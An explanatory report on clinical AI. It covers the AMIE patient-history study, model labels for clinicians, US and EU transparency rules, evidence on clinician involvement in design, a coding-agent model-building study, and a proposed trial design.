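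Of 114 patients who began, 100 finished the chat and 98 went on to their appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. They clarified or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to as many as six chats. Both counts are small, but the clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Live Well News also reports that Google's parent company paid for the study, which later appeared in *The Lancet*, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

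The treating doctors got the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses by email rather than in a cockpit. They returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16 of these, they hadn't had a chance to read the material beforehand, so a better layout wouldn't have helped. Of the other 44, they found it helpful in 33 and thought that in 25 it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some disliked getting it outside their usual preparation time because they then had to review the same patient more than once.

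AMIE's list included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients and ranked it first for 55. These figures may be too high. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement with no test to confirm it, and many of the treating doctors had read AMIE's list before they examined the patient. If the list swayed a doctor towards a wrong diagnosis, the study would have counted AMIE as right. The study had no comparison group that could reveal this effect.

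Other physicians, who weren't told which were AMIE's, rated its diagnoses and plans about as highly as the doctors' own, but judged the doctors' plans more practical and better value for money. The researchers didn't show AMIE's plans to the patients or their doctors, so nobody had to correct them. In the cockpit, the overseeing doctor would have to correct impractical plans. Penda's team instead dealt with such advice by rewriting the model's instructions.

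*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) describes a plan for a larger trial with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare the AI with standard practice in online care. Google reported in June 2026 that it had launched the study. The plan doesn't specify what screen, if any, doctors will use to review the AI's work.

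*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes AMIE's move beyond text to video consultations, so far in simulated settings. A doctor reviewing one of these in the cockpit would find the patient's words in the transcript, but not how hard the patient was breathing.

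## Labels that tell clinicians about the model

Google's cockpit shows a doctor the conversation, the note and the draft message for one patient. It doesn't show how often AMIE gets such cases right or which patients it handles badly. A group at Duke University has tried to fit facts like these about a model onto a one-page label that a busy clinician could read. Clinicians say they want much of what is on the label, but there is little evidence that they read such labels or that reading them changes a decision. The US government has decided to stop requiring one version of these labels.

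### A question about intensive care

The Duke label came out of work on a model that estimated, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model's developers, who included clinicians, meant it to prompt early conversations about how much treatment very ill patients wanted. While they were planning how staff would use it, somebody asked whether it could also be used to choose patients for intensive care.

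Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, describe a danger in an older model that predicted death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as lower risk because hospitals had sent them to intensive care and fewer of them had died. If a hospital had used those scores to decide who needed less care, it could have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

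Soon afterwards, a team of developers, clinicians and regulatory experts designed the "Model Facts" label. Sendak and colleagues don't record how many clinicians took part or which fields the clinicians asked for, so it is hard to tell how much they influenced the label.

### What goes on the page

The published example describes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The label starts with the model's name, hospital and version, then covers what the model does, how it calculates the score, how well it performs, how to use it and when not to. The layout imitates food and drug labels and includes links to the research.

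According to Sendak and colleagues, developers rarely publish directions and warnings for their models, so these are the label's main addition. The sepsis label has four warnings. Clinicians shouldn't use the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and they shouldn't let it assign treatment automatically.

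*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* explains the intensive care warning. Duke built the model for adults from their arrival in the emergency department until they left the hospital, died or entered intensive care, and didn't train it on patients already in intensive care. The model's inputs also include actions clinicians take when they suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or ordering a lactate test, so a high score may partly reflect a doctor's own suspicion. A doctor who took the score as independent confirmation would be counting the same evidence twice, and could find that out only from an explanation of how the model calculates it.

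The performance field needs more than an AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on how common the disease is. The invented pneumothorax model has the same AUC at the trauma hospital and the outpatient clinic, although far fewer of its alerts are real at the clinic. A doctor who receives an alert needs to know what share of the model's alerts are real, which is called the positive predictive value. Clinical leaders at Duke prioritized this measure for the sepsis model.

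Sendak and colleagues therefore want each hospital to have its own label, much as hospitals keep local figures on which antibiotics still work. They also want a committee to approve the model and its label, as hospital committees already do for medicines. For the trauma hospital, a short label for the pneumothorax software might look like this. (Everything in it is invented.)

| Pneumothorax alert | Version 2.1, trauma hospital |
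|---|---|
| What it does | Estimates whether a chest X-ray shows a pneumothorax |
| What it uses | The image only, without symptoms or earlier X-rays |
| Training patients | Adults at three hospitals, all X-rayed standing up |
| Performance here, standing patients | Finds 90 of every 100 cases; half of its alerts are real; about 1 in 80 patients without an alert has a pneumothorax |
| Directions | Use it to decide which X-ray to read first, then read the X-ray yourself |
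| Warnings | Not tested on children or on patients lying down; don't use it to follow a pneumothorax under treatment |

The man with the score of 0.82 had his X-ray lying down, so the performance figures don't apply to him. A radiologist could learn that from the label, but only by opening it and remembering the warning when reading his X-ray. If the image file records the patient's position, the software could show the warning beside his score and leave it off scores it doesn't apply to. The full label would still be useful to a new radiologist or to the committee that approves the software.

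Sendak and colleagues published the label as a proposal and asked for rigorous testing before anyone adopted it. They noted that researchers had tested "Drug Facts" boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms, in several randomised trials. They also left some practical problems unsolved, such as how to attach a label to an alert that reaches a doctor as a text message. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, Duke's innovation institute later made Model Facts sheets for its machine-learning projects. For Sepsis Watch, the system built around the sepsis model, the institute also collected feedback from users and invited them to help design the evaluation.

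### What radiologists in Thailand asked for

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand. The radiologists most wanted to see the heatmap and the software's confidence in each finding. They also wanted to know how the software calculates that confidence, along with its sensitivity, specificity and known weaknesses. One asked for "the range of what it's good and not good at", which is close to what the Duke label offers.

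The request for a description of the training data came mainly from the AI experts, who thought it would help users understand why the model behaves as it does. The radiologists' priorities make sense for people who read about 31 chest X-rays a day. A radiologist who knows that the software often mistakes nipple shadows for nodules can use that on the next film, but would need several further steps of reasoning to use the number of X-rays in the training set.

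All the radiologists had used such software daily for four years, and several said they had learned its typical errors and checked those findings more carefully. A list of weaknesses may therefore add little for them, though it could help a newcomer a good deal. A label could also help experienced radiologists when the company updates the model, because the errors may change, and a radiologist who doesn't notice the new version number will keep checking for the old ones.

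The order of priorities is tentative. The interviewers asked specifically about heatmaps, confidence and ways to report errors, which made those features more likely to come up. They didn't show a shared example screen or a sample label, and each radiologist answered from memory of the products they used. The radiologists warned against crowding the screen, and one AI expert pointed out that a single extra click becomes 100 clicks for someone who does the task 100 times.

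### Six workshops in Geneva

A hospital panel in Switzerland ranked its needs differently. In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) set out to develop a method that any hospital could use to decide what its AI tools should disclose. They ran six workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, each building on the one before. The first used open questions and no technical introduction, so that the researchers' categories wouldn't steer the answers. Later workshops involved ranking the possible disclosures, applying them to five uses of AI, repeating the ratings after a technical briefing, putting questions to lawyers and voting on practical solutions.

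The initial panel of 31 had 11 health professionals and three medical students. The others included patients, carers, software developers and administrators. In the ranking workshop, each person sorted cards into "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory".

| Disclosure or right | Rated essential |
|---|---|
| Being able to request human review of an automated decision | 84% |
| Main factors behind the result | 68% |
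| Documentation of the training data | 68% |
| The model's confidence | 68% |
| Environmental impact | 4% |

The first choice is a review on request, which is a service rather than information about the model. A label can give a phone number for requesting one, but the hospital has to employ someone to do the review.

The percentages would fit a session of 25 people. If so, each person accounts for four percentage points, and small differences mean little. The organisers also told participants to ignore feasibility, so nobody had to give up screen space or reading time to call something essential. Radiologists in Thailand, who were thinking of their own working day, worried more about clutter.

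The panel wanted more transparency when the AI had more influence on care. On a scale from 1 to 10, the minimum transparency they would accept rose from about 6.5 for a public information tool to more than 7.7 for one that recommends treatment. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on how AI explanations work and where they fail barely changed these ratings. In the last workshop, groups accepted 79 of 151 proposed solutions without changes. They rejected two, including a proposal to record the AI's involvement in the prescription or care plan.

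Bjelogrlic and colleagues present the workshops as a demonstration of the method and acknowledge that participants only stated preferences. The researchers did not measure whether the accepted disclosures led clinicians to rely on a tool more sensibly. They plan to do that next, with AI tools already in use at the hospital.

### Does knowing more change how doctors use the AI?

The simulated lung-nodule study, *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* (2024), comes closer to a test. Twenty radiologists and trainees from seven Dutch hospitals took a tutorial on the software's abilities and common mistakes before using it. The tutorial gave much the same information as a label, but added three example CT scans that included an obvious cancer, false positives and missed nodules. Half the participants also answered questions about the software and got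 feedback on their answers.

Participants then read seven scans, first alone and then with the AI. Half saw only the AI's findings and its confidence. The other half also saw each nodule's size, density, edge and location, as an explanation of the AI's rating.

The tutorial raised the participants' average score from 5.7 to 8.6 on an 11-question quiz about what the software could and couldn't do. The score didn't rise further after seven scans with the AI. The extra questions made no significant difference.

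Knowing more about the model didn't measurably change how participants used it, but the study could have detected only a very large difference between groups. Each group had ten people, and participants changed the number of nodules they reported in 27 of 140 readings and their follow-up advice in 12. The study compared only two kinds of tutorial and two kinds of display. Because everyone took a tutorial, it can't show how often radiologists without one would have followed the advice.

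The explanations lowered participants' trust in the software. Some noticed that it gave different cancer risks to nodules with similar descriptions. The researchers suggest that lower trust might be appropriate, since the model may be inconsistent. But two radiologists had written the descriptions, which participants believed came from the AI. The images might have justified different ratings in ways the descriptions left out. A label that explains a model inaccurately could damage trust in the same way.

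Beside each nodule, the study also showed the positive predictive value for a cancer rating or the negative predictive value for a benign one, with an icon for high, medium or low confidence. "High confidence" in cancer meant that 38% of such nodules were cancerous, while "low confidence" in a benign rating meant that 94% were benign. The percentages are useful, but the confidence labels could mislead a reader who overlooked the numbers.

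With the AI, the number of readings with correct follow-up advice rose from 94 to 100 out of 140. Seven readings changed from wrong to right advice, and one changed from right to wrong. This small benefit came from the AI and tutorial together, and all the scans were from patients with lung cancer. Some of the researchers worked at Philips, which makes medical scanners.

Training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians trained in AI literacy still showed automation bias when they used a language model for diagnosis. General training differs from a label with facts about one product, but the trial suggests that doctors can know an AI makes mistakes and still accept them.

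### Who opens the label?

There appears to be no published count of how often clinicians open labels like these. The closest substitute is the view of the US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules for electronic health records. ONC's view was that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the end of the US requirement.

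Clinicians may only need to open a label rarely. A doctor who gets 30 alerts a week and reads the label once a year opens it for about one alert in 1,500, which could be enough if the model hasn't changed. A more useful measure would be the share of regular users who have opened the label since the last update, which software that logs clicks could easily calculate.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and that some argued the label's real readers are the hospital teams that buy, approve and monitor software. Those teams can reject a model because its training patients don't resemble theirs, in which case the hospital's doctors never need to read the warning.

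### The US rule on source attributes

ONC is removing a requirement that dates from late 2023. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. Developers had to disclose 31 "source attributes", or facts about how they built, tested and maintained each tool. The requirement covered tools that come with the record software, such as a sepsis alert.

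HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the same fields as the Duke label, including the tool's intended use, uses outside its scope and descriptions of its training data. It also lists fields that aren't among the Duke label's main headings, such as who funded the tool. Nonalgorithmic uses a Medicare pilot to illustrate why funding matters. In the pilot, AI companies review treatment requests and earn a share of the savings from denials.

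Developers had to provide the information in plain language by 31 December 2024, but they could put it on the screen, in a deeper menu or behind a link. A link satisfies the rule even if no doctor follows it, so low use of these labels is weak evidence about whether doctors would use the same facts if they appeared beside an alert. ONC had tried to create demand with *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), which urged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

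About a year after the deadline, ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and "fully remove" the requirements for AI model cards, its name for these labels. ONC's fact sheet on the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, argued that the changes would reduce costs for developers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, a law firm's summary, adds that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a letter on the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label.

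The final rule was milder overall. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) confirms that the rule eliminates the model cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that the certification rules will no longer require developers to apply risk management to these tools.

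At the start of December 2026, the repeal was due to take effect on 28 December, with a few provisions following on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. After that, a hospital can still demand the 31 attributes in its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system has the bargaining power to do this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

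ONC is right that nobody has shown that these labels improve care, but the requirement had been in force for less than two years and there was little research on its effects. Removing it makes that research harder, because labels will vary more between products or disappear.

### Medical devices and the European rules

Chest X-ray software that detects disease is a medical device, so the FDA's rules matter more for it than ONC's. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It recommends that labelling describe how the device uses AI, its inputs and outputs, its performance and its known limits. A manufacturer can present this as a model card. The guidance also covers the user interface, because a radiologist may need to see a warning while reading the image rather than in a manual. FDA guidance is advisory even when final, so a company may meet the legal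 requirements in another way. Many decision-support tools inside health records fall outside FDA device review, and once the ONC repeal takes effect they will have no federal labelling rule of this kind.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, though not yet for medical devices. It classes AI as high-risk when it is part of a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which includes most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and how to interpret its output. The instructions go to the "deployer", in this case the hospital, so under the law a radiologist may never see them.

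Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge of the system understand its limits, interpret its results correctly, overrule those results and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

As passed in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until as late as August 2028. Either way, makers of diagnostic devices don't yet have to comply with the two articles in December 2026.

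Article 14 could do more for safety than adding fields to the label, because it concerns what the user can do. But awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues still showed the bias. A regulator could ask for a reader study that includes wrong AI results and measures how often radiologists overrule them, with and without the label.

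## Does involving clinicians make AI safer to use?

No published study appears to compare a medical AI designed with clinicians to the same AI designed without them, or to vary how much clinicians took part. Annalise and Google each developed a display with clinicians' help, but neither has published a comparison with one that its engineers designed alone. The closest evidence comes from a trial of a computer alert that uses fixed rules, not AI.

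### Two alerts for the same drug

In *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021), Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues randomly assigned each of 28 primary care clinics in Colorado one of two alerts. Both reminded clinicians to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart, to patients with a type of heart failure in which each beat pumps too little blood. The maker of the clinics' record software had designed one alert. The researchers designed the other with clinicians and patients, and clinicians tested it before release.

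| | Alert designed with clinicians | Supplier's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Times it appeared | 106 | 59 |
| Clinician didn't dismiss it outright | 62% | 29% |
| Clinician prescribed the drug | 15 (14%) | 0 |

The researchers stopped the trial early because the supplier's alert had not led to a single prescription. The alert designed with clinicians clearly worked better, but it's much less clear that involving clinicians was the reason. The supplier's alert didn't show the patient's blood pressure or heart rate, and a developer could learn from a textbook that doctors need both before prescribing a drug that lowers them. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the design decisions needed no input from local staff.

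Only the supplier's alert had a "dismiss" button, so 62% and 29% don't measure quite the same behaviour. The easiest way to close the new alert was to press "accept", which prepared an order for the drug. Two clinicians ordered it by accident and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, though neither patient collected them. The researchers left these two out of the 15, but two accidental orders for every 15 intended ones is a safety problem.

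The statistics are also weaker than they look, because the researchers randomised clinics but analysed the alerts as if they were independent. They dropped a planned adjustment for this because they had too few patients. The new alert wrongly appeared for two patients with a recorded allergy to beta-blockers. Neither got a prescription, but two cases can't show how often clinicians would overrule a wrong alert.

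*Redesign of a computerized clinical reminder for colorectal cancer screening* describes a smaller comparison, also without AI. Twelve primary care providers tried an existing reminder and a version redesigned to address problems found in an earlier field study. The providers rated the redesigned version better on some aspects of usability and fit with their work, but not on workload. These were survey ratings from a simulation, so they can't show whether the redesign led to better decisions.

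### What the reviews found

In *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) screened 4,318 records for studies that involved clinical staff in developing, piloting or evaluating AI, and kept 37. Clinicians mostly gave interviews, commented on prototypes or took part in usability tests, while developers chose the model and algorithm. The studies described clinicians' involvement so briefly that the reviewers found it hard to trace any design decision back to what clinicians had said.

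There is even less research on value-sensitive design, a method for building the values of the people a technology affects into its design. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that screened 819 articles on the method's use in health AI and found only nine that engaged with it meaningfully. Most of the nine dealt with personal values such as trust and autonomy, and largely ignored fairness and institutional accountability. The count shows that researchers rarely use the method in health AI, but it doesn't show whether the method works.

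*Artificial Intelligence user interface preferences in radiology* (Gill, Rainey and colleagues, 2025) found six relevant papers on radiology displays among 5,921 search results. The studies were small, used no standard outcome measures and left out radiographers. The search covered papers only up to 2023 and looked for studies of what users prefer. More studies of that kind wouldn't show whether clinicians' input makes a display safer.

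Older decision-support software has a longer record. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, combined 55 trials and found that clinicians used the systems about 34% of the time. They then tested whether any of 52 features predicted use, including whether developers had consulted local users. The two significant predictors were checking that the patient data were good enough for the software and addressing other obstacles to changing behaviour, such as the cost of a medicine.

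This is only weak evidence against consulting users. The analysis tried to separate the effects of 52 features using only 60 versions of software, and it recorded consultation as yes or no, so one meeting counted the same as a year of weekly ones. Only about one in eight otherwise eligible trials reported how often clinicians used the software. Use also isn't necessarily safe, since a clinician who opens an alert and follows wrong advice still counts as a user.

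*Decision Support Tools in Adult Long-term Care Facilities* covers 11 evaluations of tools for care homes. Staff or other stakeholders had input into nine of those tools. Of these, two had clearly positive results, four had mixed results and three had no significant effect. At most two tools were left for comparison, so the review couldn't link involvement to effectiveness.

The most favourable figures come from studies of software in general. *User involvement in software development and system success* reviewed 87 studies from 1980 to 2012. Of these, 59 found that involving users contributed to a system's success, seven found the opposite and 21 were uncertain. An earlier review, *User Involvement and MIS Success*, judged much of the research so flawed that the benefits had "not been convincingly demonstrated". Counting favourable studies doesn't correct their flaws, and a system can succeed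 without reducing medical errors.

### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Clinicians who help design an AI are usually volunteers, and Rambach and colleagues list recruitment bias among the common weaknesses of the studies they reviewed. Volunteers are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, and may understand a display that would confuse other clinicians. If the same volunteers then evaluate the finished tool, it will look better than it is.

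Teams that involve clinicians tend to differ in other ways. A company that can afford a panel of radiologists can probably afford better training images and more testing. In the Colorado trial, the alert designed with clinicians also had corrected drug lists and a round of usability tests, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Several things can change at once even within one organisation, as they did during Penda's rollout in Nairobi. In *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the 2025 report of a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, Angus, Khera and colleagues treat an AI tool as the software together with its interface and user training, and say its effects depend heavily on all of these and on the setting. Involving clinicians can change all of them, because clinicians who spend months on a design learn where the AI goes wrong and may teach their colleagues.

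*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 trials that compared decision support with and without a particular feature. Clinicians followed recommended practice far more often when advice appeared automatically than when they had to ask for it. Forcing them to respond to the advice made little or no difference. None of the features improved patients' health much.

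These results suggest that reading the research can sometimes replace asking clinicians. Without interviewing anyone, a developer who knew these results would have had good reason to doubt the first version of Penda's software, which clinicians had to open with a button.

### What clinicians notice

The best argument for involving clinicians is that they notice where a tool doesn't fit their work, which developers can't see. *From bedside to bench* gives the example of CanRisk, an online tool that predicts the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. General practitioners reported that filling it in took longer than a typical appointment. No test of the model's accuracy would have revealed this, but a single GP could have pointed it out before release. Rambach and colleagues likewise found several projects in which clinicians showed that the developers' assumptions didn't match clinical reasoning,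 and the developers then changed the system's logic or interface.

Clinicians want more say in the tools they use. In *Building a house without foundations?*, an interview study of intensive care in 24 countries, one doctor described apps with superb technology and added, "But no doctors were asked what they wanted." Most of the cancer-care staff in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* reported few opportunities to shape their tools. *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, a review of qualitative studies in primary care, calls active involvement a requirement for success. These are beliefs, though, and people may hold them partly because they dislike having tools imposed on them.

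### Why a panel isn't enough

Design panels are often small and unrepresentative. Physicians took part in nearly all of the studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed, nurses less often, and therapists only occasionally. A system designed without nurses may miss what they notice at the bedside, such as a subtle change in a patient's behaviour. A panel's size and makeup matter a great deal when a developer uses it to decide what most users need, but less when the aim is to find faults, since one person is enough to report that a form takes too long.

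Senior staff can also dominate. *Comparisons of Physicians’, Nurses’, and Social Welfare Professionals’ Experiences With Participation*, a survey on developing health information systems, calls for better ways to engage the youngest staff and non-managers. Even staff who had working hours set aside were mostly dissatisfied with how suppliers cooperated, so paid time alone doesn't solve the problem. One project in the review by Rambach and colleagues held separate sessions for physicians and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy, and a developer could do the same for juniors and seniors. A panel without juniors also leaves out the people whom wrong AI advice may mislead most.

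The most serious objection is that developers can treat a panel's approval as a substitute for testing. Rambach and colleagues cite warnings in earlier research that developers may use feedback to justify decisions they have already made. The Melbourne study showed that even sincere approval is a poor guide to accuracy. Defenders of involvement can fairly answer that clinicians ask for tests too. The intensive care staff thought robust research would do more than anything else to make them accept AI. But a company with a fixed budget may have to choose between another round of interviews and a reader study, and nobody has measured which improves safety more.

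### Clinicians who direct coding agents

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), clinicians directed model development themselves rather than only advising developers. They worked with a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs software, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A clinician described the task in ordinary language and checked the agent's summary of it. The agent then built a model and revised it up to 30 times, keeping only the changes that improved its score on a set of validation images. The researchers tried this on 12 tasks.

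One task compares results with and without a clinician's input. A clinician warned that a model for detecting pneumothorax might learn to recognise chest drains instead. The training images had no labels for drains, so the agent proposed building a separate drain detector first, and the clinician agreed. The table gives the AUC on X-rays without a drain for three of the test collections.

| Test collection | Without the clinician's warning | With it |
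|---|---|---|
| SIIM-ACR | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.873 | 0.963 |
| Nagoya | 0.701 | 0.898 |

In the researchers' own test set, the share of false positives that occurred on X-rays with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The second model would be better for the man in the emergency department, who has no drain yet.

The gains come from the warning, which an engineer could also have given, since researchers have known about the drain problem for years. The experiment also tested the model alone, not clinicians reading X-rays with its help, so the results don't show whether anyone would notice the model's errors.

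Other requests concerned the display. One clinician wanted a wrist fracture detector that highlighted the evidence behind its prediction, much as the Duke breast-imaging team had intended. The agent built one, and the hottest point of its map fell inside the marked area for 96.3% of the fractures tested. The agent also corrected clinicians. When one asked it to outline the separate chambers of the heart on a chest X-ray, it explained that their boundaries are barely visible and recommended mainly outlining the whole heart.

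The agent also wrote a guide for users of the pneumothorax model. It sensibly warned that nobody has validated the model for patients who already have a drain, among whom the model found only 55% of cases. But it also wrote that the default threshold, which finds about 60% of cases overall, favours specificity because a missed pneumothorax does more harm than a false alarm. That is a reason to favour sensitivity instead. An attentive clinician would catch the mistake, but a busy one might not, because the guide reads smoothly.

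All six clinicians who answered a questionnaire afterwards found communication with the agent efficient, and three said the models would need extensive outside testing before clinical use. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare the clinicians with a traditional development team. They say a control group is hard to form because about 90% of programmers now use coding agents every week. But the control group could use agents too, as long as the only difference was who gave the instructions.

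### A trial that could settle it

Coding agents make a proper trial more practical, because a small team can now build a working display quickly. Every team would use the same fixed pneumothorax model, so that only the display varies. The trial would need many teams, because if it compared only two displays, the better one might just have had the better designer. Teams would have the same agent, budget and published design advice, and would be randomly assigned to design with or without clinicians.

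| Arm | How the team spends its budget |
|---|---|
| Developers alone | On design work, with no contact with clinicians |
| Developers with clinicians | On five clinicians of mixed seniority who criticise each version |
| Developers with reader tests | On outside doctors who read test X-rays with each version, so that the team sees their mistakes |

The organisers would recruit the clinicians first and then assign them to teams at random, so that the most enthusiastic didn't all end up with the best developers. The trial needs the third arm because a company could spend the same money on testing instead.

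Doctors who had no part in the design would then receive identical training and each read 60 X-rays with one of the displays. The AI would be wrong on 12 of them: four missed cases, four false alarms and four marks in the wrong place. Each doctor would also read the same X-rays without AI some weeks earlier or later, in random order, to show any harm the AI added.

The main outcomes would be the share of wrong results that doctors overruled and the share of correct results that they followed. Both are necessary because a display that made doctors distrust everything would lead them to overrule correct results along with wrong ones. The researchers would also record reading time and ask doctors which display they preferred, to see whether preference predicted performance.

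The number of teams matters more than the number of doctors. Suppose the trial should detect a difference of $\delta$ = 10 percentage points in how often doctors overrule the AI's errors. Displays made by the same method might differ from each other with a standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of 10 points. With eight doctors per display, each seeing 12 errors, chance adds an error $\sigma_w$ of about 5 points to each display's result. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two arms, each arm needs

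$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 125}{100} \approx 20$$

teams. Three arms would need 60 teams and 480 doctors, more than twice as many doctors as the ChestAId trial. If displays varied by only 5 points, eight teams per arm and 192 doctors would be enough, so a small pilot to measure that variation would be worth its cost. Adding more doctors while keeping one team per arm would never settle the question.

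A reader study still can't show what happens to patients. Finding out would require hospitals to use displays from the different arms in ordinary care. Angus and colleagues suggest designs that randomise whole sites, including the stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually gets the tool but starts at a randomly assigned time. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes a quicker method, in which the record software randomly assigns versions of an alert.

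This stage would measure delays in treating a pneumothorax, cases that doctors found only on a later visit, and unnecessary scans and chest drains. These events are rare, so it would have to be much larger than Penda's randomised trial.
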